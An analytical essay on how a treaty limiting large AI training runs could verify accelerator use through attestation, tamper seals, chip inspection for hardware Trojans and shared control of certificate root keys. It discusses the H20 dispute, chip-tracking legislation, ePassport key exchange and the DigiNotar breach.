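The Proof of Cloud Alliance already works in a similar way, keeping a signed public register that matches processor identifiers to physical locations. As Sakurai describes it, members witness the machines in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags and approve each addition by majority vote. Sakurai considers this arrangement costly and suited to participants who distrust each other, as two rival states would. With only two members, a majority vote would require both to agree to every addition, but each should be able to suspend a suspicious entry alone.

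The workload looks manageable. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If endorsing each server took ten minutes, ten inspectors could finish in about 26 eight-hour days.

Two weaknesses remain. First, the owner may have extracted keys before the first visit. On Intel servers, a factory reset creates a new identifier and makes every endorsement of the old one useless. If inspectors watched the reset and then endorsed the new identifier, a key copied earlier would no longer match, unless the owner had also extracted the deeper secrets from which the processor makes its new keys. An H100's identity key is permanent, so a reset cannot replace it. Second, the owner could reset a server between visits, so that it no longer matches the inspectors' endorsement. A treaty would have to treat that mismatch as a missing report.

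After the inspectors leave, the owner could open 4471 and copy its key. The endorsement would still list 4471, and every later forgery would match it. An endorsement is therefore good evidence only as long as the inspectors can show that nobody has opened the machine. Rezabek and colleagues mention that an authority could vouch for privately owned hardware using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. A treaty would rely mostly on these enclosures and records.

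### Seals on the chip, the board and the rack

A seal on the chip would show whether someone had lifted the lid or removed the package from its board. It would do nothing against an attack like TEE.fail, which leaves the processor closed and targets its connection to memory. The H100 GPU is less exposed to this kind of attack than its host, since its main memory is inside the GPU package. This is a good reason to compute the verdict on the GPU and rely on the host as little as possible.

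A sealed cover over the whole board would protect the memory slots, the TPM and the connections between them, but it would complicate maintenance. If one percent of the 12,500 servers needed opening each month, technicians would break 125 seals. Either inspectors would have to attend each repair, or the server's endorsement would have to be suspended until they could return.

Sealing whole racks would require fewer seals, since the same fleet would fill about 1,400 racks at 72 accelerators each. But each repair would then expose 72 accelerators instead of eight, so 125 repairs a month in different racks would expose 9,000 accelerators instead of 1,000. Keeping individually sealed servers inside a locked rack would combine the advantages of both approaches, but each visit would take more work.

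Replacing a broken seal doesn't restore trust in the machine, because the owner may have copied a key while the machine was open. An owner could, for example, report a faulty fan, copy the key during the repair and wait for a new seal. Unless inspectors witnessed the whole repair, the parties would have to give the chip a new identity or retire it.

### Features that nobody can copy

A seal is useful only if the owner can't replace it with an identical one. Designers can use a physically unclonable feature, a random variation from manufacturing that not even the manufacturer knows how to reproduce. Flecks scattered in clear resin are a simple example. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they apply the seal and compare the seal with the photograph on the next visit.

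Chips have random variations too. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each of a GPU's processing units took to reach different parts of its memory, and treated the map of these times as a fingerprint. They ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 maps, about one a minute. Every map correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher. In a separate test, a simple classifier matched all 358 processing units of two GPUs to the correct GPU.

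But those GPUs were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The test doesn't show that the method can tell apart 100,000 accelerators of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim. Six hours is also too short to show much about how a map changes over years of use.

They argue that the fingerprint defeats relays because a substitute chip can't reproduce the registered map. This holds if the measurement is genuine, but an owner who controls the host could record 4471's map once and send back the stored numbers. The method would be more convincing during a visit, with the inspectors' own computer attached to the GPU. It could then reveal that someone had moved 4471's label to another chip, but not that someone had copied a key, since copying a key needn't change the memory timings.

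### How many seals to check, and how often

Inspectors could examine a random sample of seals. The chance of finding at least one that someone has broken is roughly

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

where f is the fraction of servers opened, d is the chance that an inspector notices a given broken seal, and n is the number of seals examined. The table gives results for 300 seals out of 12,500.

| Servers opened | Chance of noticing each broken seal | Chance of catching the owner |
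|---|---|---|
| 125 | 100% | 95% |
| 125 | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 21% |

Sampling would therefore work well against large-scale cheating but poorly against an owner who opened only ten servers, containing 80 accelerators in total. That may be acceptable in a treaty aimed at the largest training runs. The least certain number is d, which has to be estimated from trials in which skilled teams try to open a machine and restore its seal, with as much time and as many spares as a national laboratory would have.

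A seal also provides evidence only when someone looks at it. If inspectors came every 90 days, an owner who opened 4471 just after a visit could send false passes for three of the invented treaty's thirty-day periods before anyone saw the damage. Unannounced visits would make the delay harder to plan around. An electronic seal that reported its own condition every hour would shorten the delay, but those reports would be another form of remote attestation, and they would rely on a key that the owner could try to steal from the seal in its own building.

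An enclosure can also erase the chip's keys as soon as it detects that someone is opening it, as the proposed flexHEG treaty hardware would. This would stop the forgeries without waiting for an inspector, provided the owner couldn't disable the sensors first. But a false alarm would also erase the keys, and inspectors would have to come back and register the accelerator again.

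## The H20 dispute: when a state does not trust the chip's maker

An inspector's seal can show that an owner has opened a chip, but not what the maker put inside it. In 2025, China publicly raised concerns about what Nvidia might have put in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way to control a device or read its data. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator feared that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely.

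The regulator gave two reasons in a statement quoted by TRT World. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down was already mature. It did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

The point about lawmakers was accurate. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

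On the evening of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that the company's chips have no back doors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The article explains that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, so the regulator had not yet ruled against the company. Reber wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on Nvidia's blog, that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

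A denial like this is very hard to verify. Nvidia could hand over every document it has, and the regulator would still have to trust that the documents described the chips on sale. A search that found nothing would be only moderate evidence, since a good back door is designed to avoid detection. People can also disagree about what counts as a back door. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia could create a kill switch without any secret circuit by signing firmware that stops working on a certain date, which an owner might install for its security fixes.

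### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American pressure for tracking grew after the summons. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of the bill becoming law, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic visits to the buyer's site would also qualify, so the bill doesn't necessarily require any change to the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to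 prepare.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches. The draft would prohibit features that could disable a chip "without due process". This might not reassure a Chinese owner, because the process would presumably be American.

The industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is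 right, it supports the Chinese regulator's claim that tracking technology is mature, but it is not evidence that Nvidia can shut down an H20. In mid-November, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill.

*Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison of tracking methods so far. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location, which times a signal's trip between the chip and trusted servers, met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and mailing chips back for inspection all failed on security, and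 some failed on other criteria too. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still says that pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement.

This ranking is for an exporter who is looking for smuggled chips and has reason to trust the chip's maker. Pings would be weaker evidence between rival states. A ping identifies a particular chip only if the chip signs its reply, and a maker that kept a copy of the key could sign the reply elsewhere.

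Nvidia has meanwhile gone ahead with its own location checks. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require non-US "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI computing) to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a GPU's location from server data and signal delays, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the software supports audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites.

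Customers know about this software and install it themselves, so it isn't a back door. But it can give the American government, through Nvidia, the kind of location data that worried the Chinese regulator.

American officials have doubts about Nvidia too. Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, diverted some of them to China. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that December's congressional hearings pointed to at least "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and illustrated the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. A treaty that relied on Nvidia's signature would carry the same risk.

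According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, China has responded by buying few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed and trying to build its own. American policy adds to the pressure. McGuire writes that on 16 November the administration reimposed rules to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made by TSMC and Samsung, the leading Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers. If China comes to rely on its own accelerators, the United States will be the one receiving verdicts from chips its rival designed and made.

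### Spying, shutdown and chips built to lie

A state that hosts foreign chips can protect itself from remote commands by keeping the machines off the internet, but this doesn't protect it from chips that stop working by themselves. If accelerators needed a new licence from the maker every 90 days, for instance, the maker could shut down a disconnected data centre by not renewing the licences.

A treaty would also make complete isolation impossible, because the inspected state has to send out the chip's reports. It could read every report first and still miss a leak. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, uses a new secret random number for each signature, and anyone who has the private key can calculate that number from the signature. A maker that had kept a copy of the key could therefore build the chip to use encrypted data in place of the random number, and the signature would still be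 valid.

In the version with 384-bit keys, each signature could carry up to 384 bits. If 100,000 accelerators reported once an hour, they could leak about 115 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 24 years, but a password or an encryption key would take only a few seconds. Cryptographers have designed protocols that require the signer to mix in a random number from outside and prove that it did so. An inspected state that uses foreign chips should insist on such a protocol.

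The verifying state has a different worry when its rival made the chips. The maker could build an accelerator that signs "pass" for every workload, but inspectors would catch this by running a forbidden workload and checking whether the chip signs "fail". A careful maker would instead have the chip report correctly until it received a secret trigger, such as a particular 128-bit number in the training data. Inspectors could test the chip for decades without guessing that number.

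### Which tricks a buyer could discover

| What the maker does | What could expose it | What would probably go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps copies of device keys | Two reports with the same counter, or a report from a chip that was switched off | A copy that the maker saves for a crisis |
| Certifies a device that doesn't exist | A certificate with no matching chip in the inventory | A false identity at a site that inspectors never visit |
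| Signs special firmware | A hash that no other customer has received | A hidden function that every customer has received |
| Adds or alters circuits | A difference between the chip and its design file | A circuit that was in the design file from the start |

Copied keys are the hardest to detect because copying changes nothing in the chip. A buyer can learn about a copy only if someone uses it carelessly or an employee reveals it. Altered circuits, however, leave physical evidence, and researchers have measured how well inspectors can find it.

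### Comparing a chip with its design

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether inspectors could find such changes by photographing chips and comparing the images with the design files. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. These figures are process names, and a smaller one means smaller circuits.

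Designers assemble digital chips mostly from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. In the experiment, a red team created ten mismatches at random positions between each of four chips and its design file. Four of the ten imitated added cells and six imitated replaced cells. The blue team had to find all 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, destroying the chip, and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the photographs with the design file and cut out an image of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, where the file showed only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's image with a reference image of the type named in the file.

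The results come from Puschner and colleagues' own slides.

| Process | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the software found only half of the replacements. The false alarms were manageable, since a person could look through 360 images in a few hours.

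*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images and found every one of the original changes, so catching the missed ones did not require a better microscope. The researchers built a model of each cell type from the via positions in 50 examples, which averaged out most of the noise, and then compared cells with the models.

But the red team had picked its replacements at random, and a competent saboteur would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that perform different functions but have identical via patterns, so even perfectly sharp photographs of the vias could not distinguish them. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one at 40 and one at 90. Most are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

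The researchers altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, to see how much harm a swap could do. In the 28-nanometre version, swapping two cells gave every program full privileges. They simulated the altered design but did not manufacture it. Such a flaw could let software read secret keys or bypass firmware checks, the two things a secure element most needs to prevent.

A designer can defend against this by leaving out the look-alike cells, so that any saboteur who uses one creates a visible difference. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent.

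### From 28 nanometres to an AI accelerator

We can't tell from these results how well inspection would work on current accelerators, which use much finer processes. Dorschel and colleagues scored how similar each pair of cells looked, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre one. They expect similarity to keep rising as processes get finer, but had only one 28-nanometre chip and nothing newer. They also did not test for changes to the silicon's doping (the impurities that control how it conducts), which can alter a circuit without visibly changing its layout. Some microscopes can detect doping, but imaging a whole chip this way would be costly.

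Chip size is another obstacle. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an 814-square-millimetre H100, and longer if the finer circuits required more detailed images. A Caliptra-sized root of trust, at a quarter of a square millimetre, would take about nine hours.

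Inspectors could therefore sensibly concentrate on the secure element, but this would leave the rest of the accelerator unchecked, including the circuits that count operations. If those circuits produced a false count, a secure element that worked correctly would still sign it.

Both teams also assumed that the original design was trustworthy and that the sabotage happened in the factory or in transit. A state relying on a treaty can't assume this when the designer answers to the rival government. If the design file already contains the back door, a perfect match only confirms that the factory built the chip as designed.

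### How many chips to destroy

Because inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips are altered and that inspection always detects an altered chip. The formula for sampling seals then gives the chance of finding at least one in n random chips as

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent at n = 299. If the inspectors recognised an altered chip only 70 percent of the time, they would need 427.

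Inspectors would have to destroy far more chips if the alterations were rarer. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 1 percent is 1,000 chips. If the maker had altered only 100, the inspectors would have to destroy about 2,950 for the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had altered ten, they would have to destroy about 25,900, more than a quarter of the fleet.

Manufacturing costs help the inspectors. Factories print circuits through a set of masks, which act like stencils, so a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them. A maker that wanted to alter only ten chips would have to pay for a second set of masks and keep its use secret. If the maker altered its only set, the first chip inspected would contain the change, although the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

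One microscope would take about four months to photograph 299 secure elements and about a thousand years to photograph 299 complete H100s. The verifying state would also have to choose the chips itself, from machines already installed, because a maker choosing the samples would supply clean ones.

Sampling chips can't reveal copied keys. If the maker had kept a copy of every key on a computer elsewhere, inspectors could destroy all 100,000 accelerators to examine them and find each one built exactly as designed. Sampling also can't reveal a certificate issued for a chip that doesn't exist. Inspectors could detect one only by matching every certificate to a physical chip.

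### Reviewing the design and watching the factory

Joint design review would guard against a back door in the design file. Engineers from both states would study the file, agree on a final version and each keep a copy to compare later with the microscope images. They could also insist on leaving out look-alike cells. As with firmware, this is far more realistic for a small, open secure element than for a whole accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors and a design its maker treats as a trade secret.

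Observers at the factory could then check that the masks came from the agreed file, account for every set and copy the public keys as chips left the production line. They could not see a swapped cell. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single employee with access to the files could make the swap, and that the factory's normal process would then carry it through to the finished chips. Strict access controls and signed design files would make this harder.

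In many cases, observers would also need permission from a third government. Feldgoise notes that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but that the chips are made outside the United States.

If keys were generated in the field, for example with Caliptra's field entropy, the maker's old copies would not be enough to forge reports. A hidden circuit in the chip could still leak the new key or make it predictable, so field keys work best combined with random inspection. Neither measure stops the maker from certifying a device that does not exist. That problem calls for an inventory and perhaps for taking certification away from the maker.

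### Two secure elements from rival makers

The states could also do without a maker that both of them trust. Suppose accelerator 4471 is in China and has two secure elements, one American and one Chinese, each with its own key and certificate chain. When a nonce arrives, each element reads the accelerator's record, works out the verdict and signs it. The United States accepts a "pass" only if both signatures are valid and the two verdicts agree. Both states treat a "fail" as evidence of a violation only if both elements signed it. Any disagreement leads to an inspection.

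China might get the Chinese element's key from the company that made it, but to forge a "pass" it would now need the American element's key too. An American agency that wanted to frame China would need a false "fail" from the Chinese element. Each state is protected mainly by its own side's element and doesn't have to trust the other. The two makers are also unlikely to conspire, because they answer to rival governments.

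The protection is uneven because both elements are in a Chinese building. China could spend years trying to extract the American key, while the United States would have no such access to the Chinese one. To forge a "pass", China would therefore only need to break the American element without leaving a trace. Sealing that element and checking it regularly would still be essential.

China would also be letting an American device into its data centre. It could limit the danger by giving the device no network connection and no access to the accelerator's memory, only a narrow link that carries the record in and a signature out. Chinese engineers could monitor the link. Requiring outside randomness in each signature would close the hidden channel described earlier.

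Using two elements would also produce more false alarms. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given month, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 200 failures a month instead of 100. Either maker could deliberately make its elements fail to disrupt the treaty, so the parties would need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before replacing a whole batch.

A more basic weakness of the arrangement is that both elements read the same operation count, which the accelerator's maker controls. If the accelerator reports 10²⁰ operations after performing 10²², both elements will sign a false "pass" even when they are working correctly, and adding a third or fourth secure element wouldn't change this. The rival elements would need their own way to measure the work, such as sensors on the accelerator's power supply, and engineers would have to show that those readings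 could distinguish permitted work from a forbidden training run.

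## Passports and websites: who should hold the root key

Secure elements from two rival makers would still need certificates, because without them neither state could tell a real element from a program imitating one. Whoever holds the root key above those certificates decides which devices count as genuine, and for the H100 that is Nvidia alone. Two older systems divide this power differently. States have shared the keys for checking each other's electronic passports through a common directory since 2007, and web browsers have included a list of trusted authorities since 1995.

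### How rival states check each other's passports

An electronic passport's chip stores the holder's details and the issuing state's digital signature on them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the technical rules. According to ICAO's *ePassport Basics*, more than 140 states and other bodies issue these passports, and over a billion are in circulation.

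Each state's national key certifies the keys that sign its passports. When a traveller arrives, the border computer uses the issuing state's national key to check the signing key's certificate, then uses the signing key to check the data on the chip. No higher key certifies the national keys. *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) calls this a state-managed framework with "no single root".

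States therefore need a safe way to get each other's national keys. ICAO's *Guidance Document Migrating Country Signing Certification Authority (CSCA)* (2018) explains that states exchange their first keys through diplomatic channels. Every three to five years, a state generates a new key pair and uses its old private key to sign a link certificate containing the new public key. Anyone who already trusts the old key can check this certificate, so the new key doesn't need another diplomatic exchange. The state must give 90 days' notice and should wait two days before using the new key. The method depends on the old private key staying secret, because a thief could use it to sign a false link certificate.

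ICAO also publishes a signed Master List of national keys. Its staff held 24 key-import ceremonies in 2025, and in 13 of them a representative delivered the key in person in Montreal, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Master List of 24 September 2026 contains 597 certificates, several for each state, partly because older passports still depend on earlier keys. ICAO signs the list with a key that the UN's own passport authority certifies, so a state that accepted every entry automatically would in effect be using the UN as its root. ICAO tells recipients to set their own policies instead.

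In ICAO's example of such a policy, officials rate each foreign key green, amber or red. A key is green if a known person handed it over at an embassy or if it has a valid link certificate. It is amber if it arrived by a known route but officials have nothing to compare it with, though they can upgrade it once it has correctly verified new passports for some time. It is red if someone downloaded it from a public website and couldn't cross-check it.

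These arrangements work between states that otherwise trust each other little. The United States joined the directory in 2007, China in 2008, Ukraine in 2009, Russia in 2012 and Iran in 2014, according to ICAO's list of participants. By June 2026 the directory had 110 participants (ICAO, 2026), and the annual fee is about $18,400. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) reports that ICAO replaced the German operator with a Singaporean one this year. Nobody had to reissue a passport, because the company that runs the directory holds none of the national private keys.

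The system also contains failures well. A thief who stole one state's national key could forge that state's passports, but no other state's.

### DigiNotar: one failure affects every website

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, and the browser accepts it if the chain leads to any root on its list. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) identifies four organisations that maintain the main lists (Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google) and about 200 major issuers of certificates. Any trusted issuer can certify any site, so choosing a careful issuer for google.com doesn't protect Google's users if their browsers will also accept a certificate for google.com from a careless one.

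DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority on those lists. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its 2011 breach, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened. An intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the network containing its certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On 28 August, someone publicly posted a false certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had not revoked.

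Attackers had already been using that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since users can share an address or have several.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module. The intruder only had to control a server that could request signatures from the module, and could then use a key while it was active without copying it. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar had no record of when. Some servers had been signing routine revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active. The smartcard for one certificate authority, which served retail payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

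The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers and altered their logs, which were generally stored on the same servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues add that the software might have been able to issue a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a real one. Nobody could therefore revoke only the false certificates.

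Mozilla removed DigiNotar completely from its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the false certificates for six weeks, although some were for Mozilla's own site. At first, Mozilla exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's experts believed they were safe. Mozilla dropped the exemption after the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assessment.

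According to Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011), removing DigiNotar's root was not quite enough either, because browsers might still accept its certificates if another authority had cross-signed them. Mozilla therefore added DigiNotar's keys to a list of explicitly distrusted ones. A treaty that let several authorities certify the same chip would need a similar list, or a chip rejected by one authority might still pass under another.

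### Certificate transparency

Google introduced certificate transparency in 2013 to make false certificates easier to discover. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs that different organisations run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The website presents these promises with its certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate without them.
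4. Website owners search the logs for certificates that they didn't request.

The logs use Merkle trees, like the proposed firmware log, so an operator can't remove an old entry unnoticed. Under these rules, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate, or many browsers would have rejected it. Google could have found it within a day or so, whereas in 2011 seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and public exposure.

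The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that an authority called Fina issued without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 for an address belonging to Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it had failed to notice the certificates even though it runs transparency logs itself. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that Microsoft trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems did not.

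A log of chip certificates would be easier to monitor than a log of website certificates. With 100,000 declared accelerators, a simple program could compare the log with the inventory every hour and flag a second certificate for chip 4471 or any certificate for an undeclared chip. Each state would have a strong reason to run that program. But a log would not expose a copied key, because the thief would use the chip's existing certificate.

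### A state is not the proper authority on its own compliance

Rivals already use the passport system, and it has no common root, both of which seem useful for a treaty. But the system is suited to confirming who issued a document. In ICAO's *Epassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements*, the signature check confirms that the data came from "the proper authority (i.e. the issuing State)". A state decides who its citizens are, so its signature more or less settles whether the holder is one.

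A state can still abuse this power by giving a spy a passport in a false name, and every signature will be valid. Other states can tolerate this because they also have visas, interviews and their own intelligence, and because one false traveller usually does limited harm.

A state has an obvious interest in whether its accelerators are found to have stayed under a training limit. If the inspected state alone certified the chips' keys, it could certify keys held on an ordinary server and use them to sign 100,000 false passes, so a pass would be no better evidence than the government's own promise that it had complied.

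The methods for exchanging and renewing keys would still transfer well. The inspected state is also the proper authority on what it has declared, so it could sign a certificate for 4471 to confirm that the chip is on its inventory. The state would then find it harder to dismiss a "fail" from 4471 as the work of an unknown device, although it could still claim that someone had stolen the key.

### The candidates for an AI treaty

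Governments considered similar questions before the web's present system existed. Mueller recounts a 1994 proposal by the American security expert Santosh Chokhani for a root in every country. The national roots could have certified each other, or a UN agency could have managed a global root above them. Private companies built the web's system before governments could agree on rules, but a treaty could use either of Chokhani's options.

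| Who holds the root | Who could create false devices | Who could block honest ones | If a holder is coerced or leaves the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | The company, its government, or a thief in its signing system | The company or its government | Its government can order either abuse, or forbid it to certify new chips |
| Inspected state | The inspected state | The inspected state, though it would mostly harm itself | It can cheat without any coercion, and if it leaves, it stops certifying |
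| Verifying state | The verifying state | The verifying state | An ally could press it to block chips, and if it leaves, other parties need a new root |
| International agency | Corrupt staff, or a state that has infiltrated the agency | The agency, or members able to stall it | The host state could seize the equipment, but other members can leave without affecting the root |
| Three of five signers | Any three together | Any three together | Coercing one achieves nothing alone, but if one leaves, two refusals can block |
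| Two rival roots, both required | Only both together | Either one | Coercing one is enough to block, and if one leaves, no new chip qualifies |

Leaving the root with the chipmaker is the easiest option because the certificates already exist. States also tolerate foreign roots in commerce. When Mueller's team checked a sample of Chinese websites in 2025, foreign authorities, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share of the certificates. But an accelerator that accepts only its maker's root can't switch to another authority, as a website can in an afternoon. Leaving the root with the maker also creates a problem if its home state quits the treaty, because the other parties might want to continue with chips that the company is no longer allowed to certify.

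An international agency would belong to neither rival, and a treaty with many parties would probably need one. But if the agency held the only root key, an intruder who broke in, as one did at DigiNotar, could certify false devices in every member state, and both rivals' intelligence services would have a reason to try.

Requiring certificates from both states would protect them much as requiring signatures from two rival secure elements would. Each state could refuse to certify a false device that might be used against it, but could also refuse to certify a genuine one.

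### The arithmetic of joint signing

Suppose that n authorities exist and a device needs certificates from any k of them. Then:

colluders needed to forge = k

refusals needed to block = n − k + 1

The two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of authorities, making forgery harder also makes obstruction easier.

| Rule | Colluders needed to forge | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
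| One authority | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of 200, roughly as on the web | 1 | 200 |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |

The web's rule makes obstruction very hard, which suits commerce, but it leaves every site exposed to the weakest authority. If each of 200 authorities independently had a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With the same odds, a forger would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the signatures needed under a two-of-two rule, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance under a three-of-five rule.

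Assuming the five signers are independent is probably too optimistic. If they all used the same model of security module, one flaw could expose them all. Alliances matter even more. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two seats, China and a partner hold two, and a neutral country holds the fifth. If allies always act together, the neutral country can join either pair to forge or block a signature, so the five-seat rule works like two of three, and adding more allies to each side wouldn't change that.

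Departures also make it easier to block a signature. If one of the five signers leaves and the treaty still requires three signatures, two signers can block by refusing, though forging still takes three colluders. If a second leaves, any remaining signer has a veto. The parties could lower the requirement to two, but they should agree beforehand on the rule for doing so. Otherwise, a group might drive out other members to make forgery easier.

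A neutral third authority could settle deadlocks between two rival roots, but under a two-of-three rule, the inspected state could get a fake device certified by winning over only the neutral authority. A deadline seems safer. If the verifying state refused to certify a chip, it would have to give a reason within, say, two weeks, and inspectors would then examine the chip. The treaty would also have to say whether the chip could operate in the meantime. If it could, the inspected state might provoke disputes to use uncertified chips, and if it couldn't, the verifying state might provoke them to keep its rival's chips idle.

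### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

The best-known use of shared custody is to protect the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The system's signatures have a single root, which ICANN, a California nonprofit, administers and first signed in 2010.

About four times a year, ICANN holds a key ceremony at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia. The root key is inside hardware security modules that stay offline in a safe. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, whose physical keys open safe-deposit boxes containing smartcards. At least three volunteers must attend to activate a module. Participants follow a published script on camera, sign the working keys for the next three months, then lock everything away. Seven other people hold smartcards for restoring a backup, which would require five of them.

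These precautions address the main weakness at DigiNotar, where keys were active on servers that an intruder could reach. ICANN's root key is active for only a few hours at a time, on equipment with no network connection and with many people watching. Mundane problems can still disrupt the arrangement, as when a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days in February 2020.

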